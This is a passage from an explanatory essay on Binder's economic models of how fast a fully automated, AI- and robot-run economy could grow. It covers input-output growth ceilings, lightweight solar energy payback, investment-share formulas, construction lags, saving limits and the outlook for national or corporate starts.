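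In the two-industry example, g would rise from 0.43 to 0.94 if both industries needed half as many machines and used up the same inputs. Growth would more than double because the industries would also have fewer worn-out machines to replace.

Binder tests this with a computer program that selects the best production method for each product from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He finds 97 products similar enough to compare across at least some of those years. Robots and computing always come from the 2017 table. If the program selects a 1972 aluminium smelter, it must also use the construction methods and business services of 1972.

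Binder calculates a maximum growth rate of 1.12 a year when he uses only the products he can compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and leaves out what human workers need. With all 97 products, better management and less durable equipment, he gets 1.69 to 1.84. His overall estimate is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months.

The upper half of this range is less secure. Old machinery may not be accurate enough to make modern robots, and price indices compare machines made decades apart poorly. Binder also didn't recalculate the effect of scarcer resources, and a later calculation suggests that this omission is important. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with present methods at emergency hours and leaves out the things that serve only human workers. Without lags, the economy grows at 1.15 a year with today's energy supply but at 0.48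 if it runs on solar electricity.

### How fast the energy supply could grow

The fourth part explains this difference with payback times. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough of its own product to build that equipment again, including what its suppliers use. If that time is T years, the economy cannot grow faster than 1/T a year. In the present economy, electricity generation has a payback time of about a month, close to that of machine tools. With today's solar panels it rises to 19 months, which limits the whole economy's growth rate to 0.64 a year.

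Binder then asks how light a solar power system could be if it had to work for only one year. His panel is a plastic film with two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material. It weighs about 100 g per square metre, a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass-covered panel, and produces an average of 40 W per square metre at a sunny site. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 km.

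Such a system would repay the energy used to make it in 10.4 days. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has had to earn back that energy. With g measured per day, Binder's estimates give

1/g = 10.4 + 154g

The solution is a growth rate of g = 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. It ranges from ten days to about a month across designs with different storage and transmission distances, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at each step.

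Nobody has built this system. Panels that combine two perovskite layers are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, far less than a year. The design would also exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, a few times the world's present energy use, unless engineers found substitutes or extracted iodine from seawater.

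A fast-growing energy supply wouldn't by itself make the rest of the economy grow as fast. Even free energy would raise growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year if all other methods stayed the same, because industries would still need steel and machine tools. Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up if their methods improved, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains.

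### A ceiling for an economy that already has every industry

The calculation doesn't predict that anyone will build an economy that grows this fast. Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. djbinder asks how fast an economy could grow with today's technology if its equipment were chosen for growth, not how fast today's actual equipment could expand.

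The rate also holds only if AI and robots can already do every job. Binder assumes that they have been developed, so A, B and D leave out the cost and time of developing them. Forethought expects machines to learn physical work later than office work, partly because recording how people do physical tasks is expensive. If some repairs still needed people, the equation would no longer give the economy's growth rate.

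Averages in dollars can hide physical shortages. A dollar of electronics may buy simple cables or an advanced processor, but the table treats them as the same product if they belong to the same industry. A machine that only one company makes, such as ASML's chip-printing equipment, has almost no effect on such an average. djbinder admits he might have missed a chip shortage because chips are part of a larger sector.

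The model also treats the United States as a closed economy. It assumes that making imported parts domestically would take the same inputs and equipment that American industries use to make similar products. The calculation therefore assumes full closure, whereas the designers of seed factories had to work out how to achieve it.

The calculation leaves out minimum plant size, which is the most important omission for estimating the size of a seed. As in the AK model, the growth rate doesn't depend on scale, because if one list of outputs x solves the equation, so does a millionth of that list.

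As a rough calculation, suppose a seed's equipment is divided among industries in the same proportions as output at maximum growth, so that electronics gets 6.4%. A $1 billion seed would then have $64 million for all its electronics plants, less than 1% of the cost of TSMC's $8.6 billion plant for older chips in Kumamoto. A seed with these proportions would have to be worth about $134 billion to include one plant of that size. A smaller seed could buy its chips or use a smaller, less efficient plant, but Binder's growth rate would then need adjusting.

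## Starting from today's economy

A seed that can buy its chips can start below full size, and its owners can add money every year instead of paying for everything at the start. The seed is then a flow of investment from the existing economy, and Binder has modelled how quickly an automated industry could grow from such a flow.

### Investing a share of GDP each year

In Binder's simplest model, investors put a share s of GDP (Y) into a fully automated sector every year. The sector starts with nothing, reinvests everything it makes and grows at the maximum self-reproduction rate g. Its stock of equipment K therefore follows

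dK/dt = gK + sY

If Y stays constant, the stock after t years is

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. This happens when K reaches kY, where k is the capital-output ratio, so the time needed is

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

The table uses a k of 3 and a GDP of $32 trillion, roughly that of the United States now.

| Share of GDP invested | Per year | Years if g = 0.3 | Years if g = 0.6 | Years if g = 1.2 | Total invested if g = 0.6 |
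|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $4.2 trillion | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 | $19 trillion |
| 1% | $320 billion | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 | $2.8 trillion |
| 0.1% | $32 billion | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 | $0.4 trillion |

Binder estimates about five years at 13% of the US economy and about twelve at 0.1%. Americans now spend the 13% on buildings, equipment and housing, and he treats it as an upper limit because most of the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that an automated sector couldn't use. The 0.1% is $32 billion a year, less than TSMC is investing in 2026.

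Cutting investment 130-fold, from 13% of GDP to 0.1%, makes the wait only about 2.8 times as long. When s is small, each tenfold cut in investment adds ln(10)/g, or 3.8 years at a growth rate of 0.6 per year. The sector makes most of its own equipment, so outside investors pay for only a small part of the final stock. At 0.1% of GDP, they put in $0.4 trillion over 12.5 years and end up with equipment worth $96 trillion. At 13%, they pay for about a fifth of the final stock.

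The growth rate matters more than the amount invested. With investment at 0.1% of GDP, halving the growth rate g from 0.6 to 0.3 adds ten years. To make up for that delay, investors would have to put in about 22 times as much.

The model assumes that even a tiny automated sector can buy whatever it lacks and still grow at the full rate. This is reasonable for investment of $32 billion a year. The sector would be worth $44 billion after one year and $134 billion after about two, large enough for its electronics plants to include one the size of TSMC's in Kumamoto. An investor with $100 million a year would need 11 years to reach that size, and until then would have to buy chips or use inefficient small plants. Fixed costs such as a permanent engineering team would also take up much more of the smaller budget.

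Setting k to 3 makes the model somewhat too slow, because that figure describes the present economy, including its houses. A sector that grows by 0.6 a year must make at least 0.6 of its own value each year, so its k can't be above about 1.7. With a k of 1.7, the sector would match the old economy's output about a year sooner, after 3.6 years at 13% of GDP and 11.5 years at 0.1%.

Growth in the old economy lengthens the wait. If GDP and investment both grow at a rate r, g − r replaces g in the formula. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that pace, with k back at 3, the wait would be 4.7 years at 13% and 13.3 years at 0.1%.

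Another problem with the 13% case is that the old economy would shrink if all present investment went to the automated sector, because most of that investment replaces worn-out equipment and buildings. If the old economy could spare 5% of GDP instead, the wait would be six years.

### A model with 71 industries

The formula treats the automated sector as separate from the rest of the economy. Binder's larger model instead follows 71 American industries as they shift from their present mix to the one that grows fastest. It uses the same input-output tables as his calculation of the maximum growth rate, but with broader industry categories, because a model with 398 industries would take too long to compute.

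An imaginary planner makes two decisions for each industry at every moment: how much of its existing plant to use and how much new plant to build. The planner has to obey four rules:

- No industry can produce more than its plant allows.
- New plant can use only what is left after industries have taken their inputs, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers.
- People keep consuming as much as they do today.
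- Net exports stay the same, so all additional machines come from American plants.

A computer program then finds the plan that ends with the largest possible economy with the fastest-growing mix. If the planner had a different goal, such as making the most shoes, the best plan over a long enough period would still be to move to the fastest-growing mix first and start making shoes near the end. This result is called the turnpike theorem because drivers similarly go out of their way to use a motorway.

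Machinery and metal output double within months because both industries are very small compared with what rapid growth needs. Machinery is 1.1% of output now and 17.1% at maximum growth, so the planner can double it by building a small amount of plant. Electricity output doubles more slowly because the industry is already large and its equipment is expensive. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs energy.

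| Assumptions | Maximum growth rate | Years until utilities double | Years until fourfold | Years until eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present hours | 0.57 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing included, present hours | 0.53 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing included, day and night | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Longer hours almost halve the wait, but the cost of robots hardly affects it. Working day and night raises the growth rate and gives existing plants spare capacity from the start. Later doublings take less time because the economy by then has nearly the right mix. In the last row, the third doubling takes 1.1 years, close to the 1.0 year that the maximum growth rate implies.

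Even the slower cases would require an enormous building programme. The United States has about 1,300 GW of generating capacity. To double it in four years, utilities would have to add more than 300 GW a year, several times the recent rate.

### Construction lags and saving

These results assume that new plant starts work immediately. Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for robots that build day and night. This lag increases the time utilities take to double for the first time from 2.4 years to about four.

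He also limits how much of its output the economy can save. Without such a limit, and with consumption fixed, the planner invests more than 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. Binder admits that no real economy would hold consumption down for that long. The table gives the years until utilities have doubled and then quadrupled, with industry working day and night:

| Limit on saving | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
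|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% of output | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% of output | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

Binder thinks the first doubling will most likely take four to five years. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster.

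Lags matter more than saving. If saving is unlimited, each additional half-year of lag delays the first doubling by 1.5 to 1.7 years. The delay is longer than the lag itself because the build-up takes several rounds. The economy needs more machine factories before it can equip more steelworks, and more steel before it can build many more power stations.

In another version, consumption grows steadily from the second year, and utilities still double in about 3.2 years without lags. Consumption can't start growing at once because some industries already send everything they can spare to consumers and have to build more plant before they can send more.

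### Reusing old buildings and machines

The United States has about $50 trillion worth of buildings and equipment, much of it in industries that a fast-growing economy would hardly need. Binder therefore lets the planner demolish old plant and recover part of its value as buildings, machinery and electronics for new uses.

Recovering old capital stock for the new industry saves at most a few months, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share. Most of that stock is still producing things people need, and much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use to a factory. Asking people to put off buying cars and appliances also has a negligible effect, since durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

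Carmakers have converted whole plants in less than a year, mostly to make other vehicles, though Tesla's conversion in Fremont is for robots. Such conversions could speed up the first few years of robot production, but they would not make power stations any quicker to build, so they don't necessarily contradict this result.

### How many robots the model needs

With industry working day and night, the economy has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder assumes that each robot replaces four full-time workers, so the first 20 million would do the work of 80 million people, equal to about half the American workforce.

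Binder checks whether this is too fast by comparing it with Epoch AI's forecast that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because his is the number of robots in use and Epoch's is annual production. But if production rose from 200,000 a year to 10 million in three years, then doubled in the fourth, factories would have made about 22 million robots by then, which agrees well with the model.

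This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI's forecast covers the whole world, while Binder's robots are all made and used in the United States. If other countries wanted robots too, world production would have to grow faster than Epoch AI expects. But robots are a small part of the cost of a growing economy, so a modest delay in making them would probably matter less than a delay in building power stations.

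### Learning to automate, permits and backlogs

The model starts with machines that can already do every job. In reality, companies would need time to learn how to use them, and investors would need time to move their money. The first automated building sites would probably also be slow. But the economy might already have shifted towards automation by the time these machines exist. Forethought, for example, expects AI to direct human workers before robots replace them, which could leave the country with more factories when full automation arrives.

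Binder argues that slow adoption would only delay rapid growth. He calls a few more years "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also notes that companies and consumers have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow adoption makes rapid growth impossible, but a four-year delay would still matter to an investor deciding when to start, because it would double the time until the first doubling.

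Adoption could also be much slower. Jones and Tonetti estimate that companies have historically automated only about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, people would still do half of the tasks they do today after 34 years.

Permits could cause a longer delay than construction. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* excludes all the time companies spend on regulation and administration when it calculates faster growth rates. It also excludes order backlogs, which can last several years for turbines and transformers, because they depend on the length of the queue rather than on production time. Excluding backlogs makes sense for a mature economy that has built enough turbine factories, but in the first few years buyers would have to wait.

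The time to the first doubling rises roughly linearly with the average lag. If permits and backlogs kept that lag at two years, the first doubling would take nearly nine years even with unlimited saving. Faster permits would therefore help far more than higher saving. With a half-year lag, raising the limit on saving from 30% to 50% of output shortens the time to the first doubling by only one year.

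### Rising prices and nervous investors

A planner can assign machines to the industries that need them most, whereas investors have to bid for them. Binder expects machinery and construction workers to become more expensive at first. Higher prices would encourage owners to restart idle factories, and more people might work in manufacturing during the boom than before it.

The simple formula can include these higher prices. If machinery costs twice as much, investors get half as much for their money, which has the same effect as halving s. At a growth rate of 0.6, this adds about 1.2 years if prices stay high throughout. American machinery makers sell roughly $600 billion worth of goods a year, so spending $32 billion a year would barely affect prices, since it would take up only about 5% of their output even if it all went on machinery. Spending $4.2 trillion a year would be impossible until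 machinery makers had expanded, even if half of it went on buildings.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* warns that a surge in demand could also push up the price of computing hardware, though it expects better technology to bring it down again. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* worries more about ordinary households, whose wages might fall while energy and raw materials became more expensive. Interest rates could also rise sharply, because investors would compare every loan with the return on robot factories. People who lost well-paid jobs might then be unable to refinance their debts. Binder's planner has to protect consumption, but a market wouldn't do so automatically, and governments might slow the boom to protect people.

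Investors might also lose confidence before the new industry can support itself. In a model by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero, investors' optimism helps finance an investment boom. The economy settles at a permanently higher level of capital if companies install enough equipment before investors correct their beliefs. Otherwise the transition fails, though the equipment remains.

In Binder's simple model, the automated sector needs outside money for only a short time. If investors put in 1% of GDP for two years and then stop, and the sector keeps reinvesting its own output, it matches the old economy after 9.3 years rather than the 8.7 years it would take if they continued. If investors stop after one year, it takes ten. But a sector that still depends on imported parts or human repair crews may not survive a crash, so their withdrawal is most dangerous before full automation works.

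### Could one company or country start alone?

The formula works for any investor, with dollars in place of shares of GDP. A company that invested $10 billion a year would have equipment worth $134 billion after 3.7 years and would match today's US economy after about 14 years. A country with a GDP of $500 billion that invested a tenth of it each year would double its economy in 4.9 years and match today's US economy in just under 12 years.

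So a small starting budget doesn't rule out an investor who can buy the machines. At half the growth rate, the same country would need 21 years to match the United States. Growth could easily be that slow if the country had to make poor substitutes for advanced chips or machine tools. Access to suppliers therefore matters more than the country's size.

Binder argues that it would be hard to stop an automated economy because someone could build it almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, the industry could move to another. Even if the United States and China both held back, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. He adds that a country with few people but an automated industry could become a major military power, since it would need few workers or soldiers.

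This argument is stronger for a large country than for a small one. A newcomer would depend on foreign suppliers during its first years, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Governments can also restrict the AI itself. Binder notes that the American government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Such controls might not stop a determined country forever but could delay it while others doubled their output. If output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output.

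A company would also need land, power and permits from some government, so a government that owned the industry would have an advantage over a private investor. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian states might have such an advantage and win the industrial race even if they were behind in AI. In Binder's model, these states would gain about a year from their power to force people to save. They would gain more if they could approve and build power stations much faster than their rivals.

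### Whether it is likely

Grilo's objection that an industrial explosion may be possible without being likely also applies to these timelines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder answers that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He writes that they may be right, but that this is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

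The answer is more reliable for the maximum growth rate than for the years before the economy reaches it. Saving, permits and prices would affect how soon output doubled even if robots could do every job. Binder's model shows how much some of these factors matter, but doesn't predict what investors or governments will choose.

A bet made in August 2026 gives some idea of how much informed people disagree. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports that MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on American GDP per person rising by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. At these odds, the first group should expect to profit only if the chance of such growth is above 20%. The blog's author sides with Moll.

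Binder's model measures physical output rather than GDP, so the bet doesn't test it directly. GDP could rise more slowly than output if goods became very cheap, or it could rise quickly because AI transformed office work. If the two measures moved together and investors put in 13% of GDP, the simple model with g at 0.6 would produce a year of 15% growth within about three years of full automation. MacAskill's side would then win this way only if machines could do every job by early 2031. If investors put in 1% of GDP, reaching 15% growth would take about seven years, so full automation would already have to be here.
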